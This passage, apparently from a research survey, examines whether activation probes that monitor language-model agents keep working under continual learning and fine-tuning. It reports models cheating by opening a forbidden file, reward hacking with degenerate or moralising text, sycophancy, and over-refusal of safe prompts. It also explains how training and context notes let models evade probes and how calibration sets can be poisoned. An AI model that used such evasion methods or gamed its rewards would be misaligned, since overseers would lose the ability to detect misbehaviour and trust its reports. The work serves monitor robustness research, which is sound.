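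The first term does not favour this result, since an update made for other reasons can just as easily raise the open cheat's score as lower it. But if the score rises, the model gives the answer less often, and if it falls, the answer persists and may become more common. Over many updates, training therefore favours answers whose activations happen to score low. This pressure is much weaker than that of a gradient through the probe, but Wong and colleagues found that ordinary reward penalties were enough to produce representation evasion.

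Some training methods reward changed activations directly without computing a gradient through the probe. Evolution strategies make small random changes to the weights of many copies of a model, then move the model towards the changes that earned the most reward, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains. Suppose two copies write exactly the same successful cheat, but the probe scores one 0.9 and the other 0.6. Their net rewards are 0.1 and 0.4, so the method moves the weights towards the second copy. Random trial and error therefore restores the second term if the probe reads each copy's own activations.

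Training language models by trying out different weights is still unusual. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), which applied evolution strategies to models with billions of weights, notes that reinforcement learning for language models overwhelmingly explores different actions rather than different weights. However, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the fewest probe flags is also choosing between sets of weights, and this choice can favour changed activations.

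### Learning from selected episodes

Most of this argument also applies when a model learns by imitating episodes that a monitor has let through. Ordinary supervised training gives every example the same weight (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024), and screening gives the dropped examples a weight of 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes this kind of training as a sum of log π times the reward over only the successful examples. The gradient again contains ∇log π but no ∇s, so it changes which text the model writes but doesn't directly push the model to change its activations for a given text.

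If a developer set the threshold at 0.5 and kept only the passing, unflagged answers from the table, the honest pass and the clean-reading cheat would remain. Both would get a weight of 1, so the small preference for honesty in the reinforcement learning example would disappear. Training would not directly discourage the open cheat, which would become rarer only as the other two became more common. In an experiment by Fel and colleagues, dropping the episodes in which a model looked at a forbidden file prevented the habit in only one of three runs.

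The argument about moving activations depends on when the probe scores the data. If it scores a fixed dataset once, before training starts, later changes in the learner's activations can't affect which examples the model learns from. Continual learning usually repeats a cycle in which the model writes new episodes, the probe scores them using the updated activations, and the model trains on those that pass. A cheating episode whose score has drifted below the threshold will then enter the next dataset.

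### Learning through notes

As the password file example showed, an agent can also learn to avoid a monitor when its weights never change. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that samples a group of answers and compares them, as GRPO does, but turns the comparison into a written lesson and adds it to the model's context. If a probe's penalty influenced which answers ranked highest, the lessons could steer the model towards text that scores low on the probe, which would be semantic evasion without any gradient.

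A note is part of the agent's input, so it can change the activations for everything that follows. The two-term formula doesn't apply to this change because it describes changes to weights. The two-model test also fails, because the original model and the agent are the same network.

Such changes can be large. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then put different conversations before the questions. After a conversation about the model's own consciousness, the answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" switched positions along that direction, so those labelled false appeared true. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. The weights and the answer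 tokens did not change.

A note such as "the operations team has approved this script" might similarly lower a probe's score for a harmful command, though Lampinen and colleagues did not test a deception probe or an agent's notes. A developer could check for this by scoring the same command with and without the notes before it. A lower score with the notes wouldn't always be a mistake, because the team may really have approved the script.

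## Do probes keep working when a model is updated for other reasons?

Probes usually keep working after a developer compresses a model, but they often lose accuracy after further training, even when the training has nothing to do with the monitor. A drop in a continual learner's probe score therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent has learned to evade its monitor.

### How often updates break a probe

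*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes again. Three of the probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, prompts containing personal information, and prompts where a bad answer could do serious harm. A fourth, the refusal probe, was trained to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe.

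Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to train an adapter. Duan trained one adapter to follow instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to remove personal information from text, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. For the seventh, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on top of a quantized model.

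With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 combinations, after Duan left out 360 for which Gemma had no public quantized version. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and a probe with a final AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
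| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference makes sense, because quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, while an adapter is meant to change it. Merging an adapter into the weights barely changed the results, so the damage must come from the change in weights and not from how the adapter runs.

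Some probes were much more fragile than others, with large drops in 57% of combinations for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes prompts and 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property that training can easily displace, and some adapters had directly retrained how the models handle it. But the refusal probes mostly kept working with adapters that retrained refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

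These figures may understate the problem for agents. Duan's main probes read the last token of the prompt, whereas a monitor for deception or cheating usually has to read the model's output. In a check on 12 combinations, probes that read the response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Each model also went through only one update, while an agent that learns as it works could go through hundreds.

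### Good rankings with the wrong threshold

AUROC measures only how often harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, so it can stay the same while a fixed threshold stops working. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts follow the same curve with mean 2.5. The AUROC is 0.96, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 57% of harmful ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.96, but the monitor now flags 9% of harmless prompts and 88% of harmful ones. If the update subtracts 1, it flags 0.04% of harmless prompts and 20% of harmful ones.

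Public models show the same effect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. They ran 18 tests on 16 such updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned version. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that test and changed by no more than that in any other, and all 18 probes would still count as working by Duan's criteria.

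The one test in which the rate fell is more worrying for safety. When version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1, the probe flagged 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, although AUROC barely moved (0.978 to 0.973). The prompts were the same, and nobody had trained the model against the probe. A developer who saw only the flags might have concluded that users were making fewer harmful requests. One case isn't enough to tell how common such drops are.

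Small updates late in a model's training may degrade probes less. In the tests on the later post-training stages of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, two open model families, the false-positive rate never changed by more than about a quarter. Each update to an agent may have a similarly mild effect, but the effects could add up.

However, routine safety training can greatly raise a probe's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on different datasets and measured this rate at the worst-affected layer. After 25 steps, it was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety data, though further safety training did not make it worse. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that signals harm. So although refusal probes kept their AUROC after refusal training in Duan's study, their thresholds may still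 have needed adjusting. The two studies also found AUROC losses of different sizes. The median loss in Shire and Kim's nine fine-tuning runs was 0.009, about a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA, and Shire and Kim could not explain the difference.

Most of the change in the false-positive rate comes from changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores. If those scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a threshold T flags a share of about

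1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

of harmless prompts, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Shire and Kim didn't assume a perfect bell curve when they tested this explanation. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and spread, and this reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Matching the mean alone worked in 46.

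Developers can use the formula to check for changes in the rate without new labels. They can keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through each new version of the model and compare the estimated rates. In the first group of tests, this check detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria. The formula-based check correctly raised no alarm in 90% of the other cases.

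Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within a few percent of its target, but a reset doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the Mistral case with 15% false positives, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. The stored prompts also need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Refreshing the set from an agent's recent work carries a similar risk, because that work may include behaviour the monitor should catch.

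### Has the information moved or gone?

When a frozen probe fails, the model may still represent the property in a different way, or it may no longer represent it. For example, the earlier probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If the average activation is (1.5, 0.5) for deceptive answers and (0.5, 0.5) for honest ones, the probe scores them 1.5 and −0.5. If an update moves the deceptive average to (0.5, 1.5), its score falls to −1.5, below the score for honest answers, but a new probe that uses the second number could still distinguish the two. If the update instead makes the activations for both kinds of answer identical, no new probe on that layer can distinguish them.

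Retraining a probe on the updated model helps show whether the update removed the information the probe relied on or moved it. In Duan's study, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 combinations, so most of the information had moved.

Duan also repaired probes without any new labels. This method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then computes

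score = w · (A h′) + b

where h′ is the new activation. Of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The standard was fairly lenient, since it required only that a probe regain half of its lost AUROC or end above 0.70. But the typical result was much better than that. For personal information, realigned probes reached 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

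Realigning a probe doesn't reliably make its old threshold usable again. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix, each on 27 cases, and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. A developer who realigns a probe should also check its threshold.

Refitting a probe doesn't always fully restore the accuracy it loses during reinforcement learning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studied published checkpoints of an Olmo-3 model trained with a coding reward. The probe identified which of several tasks in the prompt belonged to a named item. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71% during training, and refitting raised it to only 79%. The model also became worse at recalling such pairs, so some of the information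 may have been lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap between frozen and refitted probes doesn't measure how much information moved and how much disappeared, and that a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that ordinary reinforcement learning could break even general deception probes.

How well a probe keeps working after an update also depends on where it reads the model's activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, using probes for information such as a text's authorship. Probes that read activations at the text changed little. But post-training reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, the information there became harder to read on at least one dataset, even with newly trained probes. Together with Duan's result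 for responses, this suggests that monitors of an agent's decisions become unreliable sooner than monitors of its input.

Developers can also build probes that depend less on how a particular model arranges its activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations for several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Rotating all the activations together leaves these angles unchanged. After LoRA and QLoRA updates, probes that used these angles lost less accuracy than standard ones, and the developer only had to run the anchors through the updated model. But these probes can still fail badly. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem were close to guessing on GPT-OSS-20B (AUROC 0.52), although a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B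 itself reached 0.79.

### Maintaining a monitor for a changing agent

Because these failures are common and often repairable, a developer needs a routine for finding and fixing them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested such a routine on Llama-Guard-3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Probes used the model's activations to estimate whether each classification was wrong. The experiment didn't test model updates, since the classifier stayed fixed while its inputs changed, but the same steps apply when a model is updated.

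Sandoval and Topcu gradually added ten new kinds of harmful material to the traffic, ten times each. When the estimated errors rose enough to set off an alarm, they labelled 300 items and updated the probes. They accepted the update only if, on 300 other labelled items, recall was at most 5 percentage points below its old level and wrongful blocking at most 5 points above. Otherwise they labelled more items, for up to four rounds, and if that failed they fine-tuned the classifier itself. This repaired the system in 79 of 100 cases, 64 of them in the first round. The median number of labels used was 600. Using all the data they had would have repaired 87.

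The acceptance test was too noisy to guarantee a good repair, because the standard error of recall was 3–7 points and the tolerance was 5. At 80% recall, cutting the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,600 labelled bad cases.

An agent that updates often needs a somewhat different version of each step:

- **Trigger:** Every change to the weights should trigger at least the label-free threshold check. At Cursor's pace of about 1,750 releases a year, spending 600 labels on each would take over a million labels. Developers can save labels by checking the most vulnerable probes first. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the combinations, its predictions found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did.
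- **Test set:** The developer needs harmless examples to measure false alarms and labelled bad examples to measure detection. Both should stay out of the agent's training data and notes. Shire and Kim show why harmless examples aren't enough. In three of their simulated attacks, an update hid one category of harm from the probe without triggering the label-free check or the AUROC check. A small secret set of labelled harmful prompts exposed all three, although the attacks had not tried to get past it.
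- **Recalibration:** It makes sense to try the cheapest repair first, by resetting the threshold, then realigning the activations and finally refitting the probe with new labels.
- **Acceptance rule:** The developer should compare each version with the original standard as well as with the previous release. If every update costs half a point of recall, each one easily passes a comparison with its predecessor, but twenty of them cost 10 points.
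- **Escalation:** If no repair passes, the developer can return to the last version that the monitor could read or use a slower monitor. Sandoval and Topcu could safely fine-tune their classifier because it was part of the safety system. Training an agent until its own monitor gives good results would create a leak.

Even a careful routine can miss a failure that raises no alarm. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu added several kinds of harmful material one after another, and after each successful repair they included that material in the definition of normal traffic. Two of the five sequences ended with new material that never raised an alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled anything, so nobody could tell whether the system was still working. Regular checks of randomly chosen episodes would reduce this risk.

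### Why did the score fall?

When an agent's average score or flag rate falls after an update, the agent may be behaving better, its activations may have drifted innocently, or it may have learned to evade the monitor. Ignoring false alarms, the flag rate is

flag rate = rate of bad behaviour × recall

If an agent cheats on 5% of its tasks and the monitor catches 80% of the cheating, the monitor flags 4% of tasks. Suppose the flag rate later falls to 2%. The agent might now cheat on 2.5% of tasks, with the monitor still catching 80% of the cheating. It might instead still cheat on 5% with the monitor catching 40%, or cheat on 10% with the monitor catching 20%.

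A model's behaviour can easily get worse during ordinary training. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. The model's score on a combined measure of refusals, truthfulness and bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100, although none of the training was meant to make it less safe. A developer can't assume either factor in the formula stays constant.

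Four measurements help to separate the explanations:

| Measurement | Better behaviour | Innocent drift | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of bad behaviour, judged without the probe | Falls | Need not fall | Stays high |
| Updated model's score on old bad answers | Little change | Falls | Falls in representation evasion |
| Original model's score on new bad answers | Little change | Usually little change | Falls in semantic evasion |
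| Fall in score when the monitor can't influence training | May be the same or smaller | The same | Smaller |

The first measurement is the most important, but it can take a lot of work. In a random sample of 400 tasks, a reviewer would find about 10 cases of cheating if the rate were 2.5% and about 20 if it were 5%. Either rate could easily produce 15 cases by chance. With 2,000 tasks, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, which are much easier to tell apart.

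The second measurement needs far fewer labels. If the updated model reads 100 old transcripts known to contain cheating, the monitor should flag about 80 of them if its recall is unchanged and about 40 if recall has halved. But old transcripts can't show whether the agent has found new ways to cheat, so the developer also needs the third measurement. An innocent change in the agent's writing style could also lower the original model's score.

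The hardest distinction is between innocent drift and representation evasion, because the activations can look the same in both. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against a frozen probe lowered the scores of harmful and harmless answers alike. The harmful answers fell below the threshold, but a new probe could still separate them from the harmless ones. Duan's updated models showed a similar pattern without being trained against a probe. Neither a general fall in scores nor a successful refit can therefore rule out evasion.

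Only the fourth measurement, a comparison with a model trained without the monitor's influence, addresses this directly. The comparison is feasible for a short training run, but nobody can repeat an agent's months of work with real users. A developer could train a second copy on the same logs after removing any penalties based on the monitor. But if the monitor had blocked some of the agent's actions, the logs would still contain what the agent did instead.

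## What happened when models were trained directly on probe scores?

Training on probe scores improved the models' behaviour in most published experiments. The main exception was when the only training signal was a gradient through a frozen probe, which the models quickly learned to evade. Training with gradients through a probe also made that probe much less accurate, although a newly trained one worked about as well as before.

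Several studies from 2024 and 2025 found that models can learn to hide their activations from some probes when deliberately trained to do so. The experiments in this section were instead meant to make models safer or more honest.

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes an attempt to teach two models not to help with harmful requests, guided only by a probe. The models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose tendency to refuse the researchers had first removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never learned to refuse. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token of its answers from the layer 19 activations. Training backpropagated through the probe's score into the model, and a KL penalty on ordinary instructions preserved the model's other abilities.

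In one version, the probe stayed frozen. In another, the researchers trained it a little further after every step so that it kept up with the changing model. Each time, they reused the same 1,500 labelled answers with new activations.

To measure harm, they used StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer would be to someone planning harm. Training against a frozen probe brought the probe loss down to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on 100 test prompts. The updated probes did much better, as the scores on 40 other harmful prompts show:

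| Training | Mistral | Llama without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 frozen nonlinear probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Updating the probe probably helps because it removes the reward for simply shifting all the activations. Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. A shift that lowers every score by 3 brings the harmful average down to −1, which is low enough to end the penalty. But if the researchers then refit the probe, the boundary moves back between the two groups and the harmful answers score about 2 again. The penalty returns and lasts until the model writes something else.

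The same method made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. The MASK test establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say the opposite. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe and to 75% with a group of updated linear probes. With only 100 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the improvement over the original model is more certain than the difference between the two probe designs. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained model explained that the dinosaur was real.

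### What replaced the harmful answers

A model can get a low probe score without giving a good answer. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. It answered other harmful requests with programs that only looked like malware, or with broken text, such as a list of numbers counting upwards. At the chosen checkpoints, at most 1% of responses were explicit refusals, and a large share were broken text, especially from Mistral. The models mostly stopped giving harmful help, so this isn't evasion, but a developer wouldn't want these responses either. After the honesty training, by contrast, the answers stayed coherent.

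Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same models but used a detached score as the whole reward. Their probe scored activations along the line from the average safe answer to the average harmful one. In the main version, it read a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text that the learner had written. Each token was charged for the harm in the text from that point on:

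G_t = z_t + γ z_{t+1} + γ² z_{t+2} + …

Here z is the harm score of a token, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a token's responsibility for later harm fades with distance. With γ = 0.9, a harmful token ten places later counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Fel and colleagues got the best results when responsibility reached back only 1–10 tokens. A longer reach also penalised the harmless opening of an answer.

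This reward lowered harmfulness from about 0.7 to 0.01 on the 100 test prompts for both models. With an attached score from the updated probe, harmfulness was 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama. The comparison somewhat favours the detached method, because Fel and colleagues tried more kinds of settings for it and ran each setting only once.

The improvement also came with more refusals. Models trained with the frozen copy refused 14–20% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 2–10% for the attached method. Fel and colleagues had used those prompts to choose checkpoints. On safe prompts they had not used for this, the trained Mistral answered 67%, down from 91%, and the trained Llama answered 81%, down from 89%.

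Longer training made the answers much worse. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01 and the original probe still worked, but both models responded to harmful requests with long moralising speeches or chains of refusal phrases that filled the 256-token limit. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts used for choosing checkpoints, and Llama answered 58%. Long training with the attached method eventually produced repeated letters and phrases. An agent that learns for months could easily go through more updates than these runs did, so a developer would need to check that its answers are still useful as well as harmless.

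Ordinary learning can also undo the benefits of training against a probe. In the study that introduced the attached method, the researchers gave the trained Llama models another 75 training steps on 400 harmless conversations. The harmfulness of the model trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that the probe training had added only a small adapter to a model without refusals, and further learning overrode it. Whatever the cause, this is a serious weakness for an agent that keeps learning from everyday work.

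### Cheating with a forbidden file

In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, the model could earn the full reward either honestly or by cheating. Qwen3.5-9B played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt stated a range that contained the target. A file named target.txt contained the exact number, but the instructions told the model not to open it. A solution on attempt n earned

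1 − 0.2 + 0.2/n

so a first attempt earned 1, a second 0.9, and a failure nothing. There was also a hidden pattern: the target was always the lowest number in the stated range. The model could therefore get the full reward by opening the file or by noticing the pattern. Fel and colleagues counted every solution without the file as honest.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of episodes to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations made no difference.

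The probe-based penalty took the highest token score in an episode and compared it with the other attempts at the same task:

penalty = 0.4 × (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, an episode that scores 0.7 is penalised by 0.8. Because scores are compared within the group, lowering them all by the same amount doesn't change the penalties. Fel and colleagues also reduced the penalty when the rewards in a group differed little, and it fell to zero when they were all equal. If all 32 attempts in a group opened the file and succeeded at once, none would be penalised, so the method has to act before cheating becomes widespread.

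Training on the probe score nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, whether the score was detached on the learner's activations, attached on the same activations, or computed with a separate frozen model that read the learner's text. By the end of training, 96–98% of episodes ended in honest solutions. Dropping the cheating episodes worked in only one of three runs. The attached penalty may have succeeded here without an updated probe because training also rewarded the model for solving the task honestly.

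The effects carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, where a forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary Countdown training, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. Models trained with a probe penalty opened the file in at most 0.4% of episodes. They solved 48–60% honestly if the penalty had used their own activations and 71% if it had used the frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B. The frozen model is much larger than the learner, so the better result may come from its size rather than from freezing.

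### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Screening can also fail because no training examples stand out as ones to remove. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic when it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured how often the model abandoned an answer after a user objected, for instance by saying the answer was wrong. A language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 of the roughly 125,000 pairs with the help of a probe reduced sycophancy only slightly.

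A different penalty worked. It measured how strongly the model's preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy direction:

dependence = (rate at which the preference changes along the direction) × (amount of activation along the direction)

Training minimised the average square of this number. Sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level, and the model kept the gains from preference training on six benchmarks. The original sycophancy direction became a slightly worse detector (its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931), but a new linear probe was still perfect on the test data.

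Unlike an ordinary probe penalty, this one allows the model to represent sycophancy as long as its preferences don't depend on it. However, the penalty also reaches zero if the model stops representing sycophancy along that direction, so a developer who uses such a penalty still has to test the monitor separately.

### Which probes still worked afterwards

Newly trained probes recovered almost all the lost information in these experiments. In the first study, their AUROC for distinguishing harmful from harmless answers was 0.88–0.89 before training with updated probes and 0.85–0.90 after. For dishonesty, it was 0.99 before and 0.98–0.99 after.

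The dishonesty result depends on the data, because a monitor that is nearly perfect on one kind of lie can be mediocre on another. On the MASK conversations, new probes reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 after it, so training did little damage.

In the Countdown runs, training with the score attached reduced the original probes' balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of forbidden and permitted actions that a probe classifies correctly. The other variants kept 0.87–0.90, and refitting the probes restored 0.97–0.98 in every case. For these measurements, Fel and colleagues had each trained model read stored episodes written by the original model, so a change in writing style could not affect the result.

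Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so a shift in scores could explain part of that fall. It can't explain the results on harmfulness, where the original probe got worse at ranking harmful answers above safe ones. With an attached score, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers updated the probe used in training. After 400 updates on Mistral, it was 0.30, which means the probe usually scored safe answers higher than harmful ones. Original probes at other layers, from about layer 6 upwards, also lost accuracy, so a developer couldn't have avoided the problem by reading a nearby layer.

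A further test suggests that the gradient through the probe caused the drop in its AUROC. Fel and colleagues started with a training method that sent no gradient through the learner's scored activations, then added a penalty from the original probe that did. With the penalty, the probe's final AUROC was 0.67 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 without it.

With a detached score, the original probe kept an AUROC of about 0.84–0.86, whether the reward came from the learner's own activations or from the frozen copy. At least over 50 updates, removing the gradient seems to have protected the probe, while freezing the scoring model added little. Over longer training, a frozen copy also has the advantage that changes in the learner's activations can't alter the reward for a given text.

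### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as facts. Like Fel and colleagues, they work at Goodfire, a company that develops ways to read and shape models' internal representations. They had Gemma 3 12B answer questions on subjects such as biology, law and history.

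One probe located the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimated whether each was false. The system then showed the model a suspicious claim in a separate conversation and asked it to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Two more probes judged the withdrawals and corrections, using a frozen copy of the original model. The reward was, in essence,

readability × specificity × probe score

The frozen copy also rated each correction's readability and specificity. Because the formula multiplies the three parts, an unreadable or vague correction earned no reward, however good its probe score. This is a sensible protection against broken text like that in the harmfulness experiments.

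With the probing system running, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. At the original model's average of about 15 unsupported claims per answer, that would leave about six. The total has three parts:

- **Fewer false claims (10 points):** The trained model made fewer false claims even without the probing system.
- **Corrections during writing (35 points):** The system inserted corrections into the answer while the model was writing it, and the model made fewer errors in the rest.
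- **Repaired claims (13 points):** Corrections and withdrawals resolved some of the remaining false claims.

Much of the benefit therefore comes from continuing to use the monitor. Even the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as the original, so it was not simply saying less.

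The probes remained useful after training. On the trained model's activations, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. The probes that had supplied the rewards also still worked. When used to choose the best of 32 responses to a false claim, they had almost the same success rate with the trained model's activations as with the original model's. That comparison used one training run and tested only how the probes ranked responses, so their scores could still have shifted.

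There are two reasons to be careful with the 58% figure. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers, so a false claim that Gemini tends to accept could escape both checks, though Prasad and colleagues did audit some labels by hand. Second, they acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training than the 360 steps they used.

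### Was a good answer easy to find?

The experiments used different rewards, and the researchers tested different probes afterwards, but in all of them the model could find an acceptable answer fairly easily.

| Experiment | What training favoured | Probe tested afterwards | Easy way to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, attached score | Activations that an updated probe scored as safe | New probe worked; original probe did not | Write anything harmless |
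| Lying under pressure, attached score | Activations that an updated probe scored as honest | New probe worked | State what the model already believed |
| Harmful requests, detached score | Text that scored as safe | Original and new probes worked | Refuse |
| Countdown | Correct solutions with low probe scores | Original probe failed only with an attached score; new probe worked | Notice the pattern in the targets |
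| Hallucinations | Good corrections and withdrawals | Monitoring and reward probes worked | Withdraw the doubtful claim |

For hallucinations, Gemma could easily start earning rewards by admitting uncertainty. Before training, 69% of its withdrawals were good, while only 15% of its attempts to correct a false claim succeeded.

An agent with a difficult job may not have a good answer available, as in the earlier coding example, where it couldn't pass honestly. None of these experiments tested that situation. They show that a probe can usefully steer a model towards a good answer when one is available, but they don't show that the model would choose to fail honestly rather than cheat and disguise it well.

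### Why the researchers prefer different designs

The two groups that worked on harmful requests disagree about design partly because they use the probe for different purposes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* aims to change what a model represents, because a capable model might learn to produce answers that only look aligned. An attached score acts directly on the representation. This training makes the original probe unreliable, but the researchers consider the model monitorable if a new probe can still read it.

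Fel and colleagues also want the original probe to keep working, and a detached score suits that aim better. The drawback is that in their long runs, the training pressure shifted to the text. A frozen copy can read strange, repetitive answers reliably and still give them an excellent score.

Replacing the original probe takes little work if the old labelled examples are still representative. The first study refitted its probes many times with the same 1,500 answers. Replacement is harder for an agent that learns for months, because the old examples may not include its new kinds of misbehaviour. If the developer has to use a probe score in training, a detached score from a frozen copy therefore seems safer for such an agent. Failures are then more likely to show up in text that people can read, although a clever disguise would be harder to spot than a moralising speech.

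## Where does the information go when a probe stops reading it?

When training makes a probe fail, the property it detected has usually moved to another direction in the activations, where a new linear probe can find it. The property can also disappear from that layer, or remain in a form that no linear probe can read. Fel and colleagues explain how this happens using a model small enough to work through by hand. They delete the direction that encodes a property and then continue training, which acts like an extremely strong penalty on that direction.

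### Removing one direction from a small model

The model has two layers. The encoder multiplies the input x by a matrix W to produce an activation, z = Wx. The head turns the activation that reaches it, h, into a prediction, w · h. The input contains core features, which the model should use, and one unwanted feature, u. Both kinds of feature help predict the correct answer, so the model learns to use both.

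The researchers then find the direction a, a vector of length 1, along which the encoder writes u. They remove it, so that the head receives

h = Pz, where P = I − aaᵀ

The matrix P is a projection. It deletes the component of z along a and leaves the rest alone. Training continues with P fixed, and the column of W that encodes u, called W_u, changes at the rate

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) × E[δu]

where δ is the prediction minus the correct answer, and E means the average over the training examples.

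Pw is the part of the head that remains after the removal. It has no component along a, so the old encoding of u gets no gradient and does not change. All the change is in the direction Pw, which the head already uses to read the core features. E[δu] measures how strongly the errors depend on u. It is zero in a fully trained model, but it jumps after the removal because the predictions then lack u's contribution.

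Neither Pw nor E[δu] depends on how well the new direction already encodes u, so the new encoding grows from the first step, even if it starts at zero. If u didn't help with the task, E[δu] would stay at zero and the new encoding wouldn't grow.

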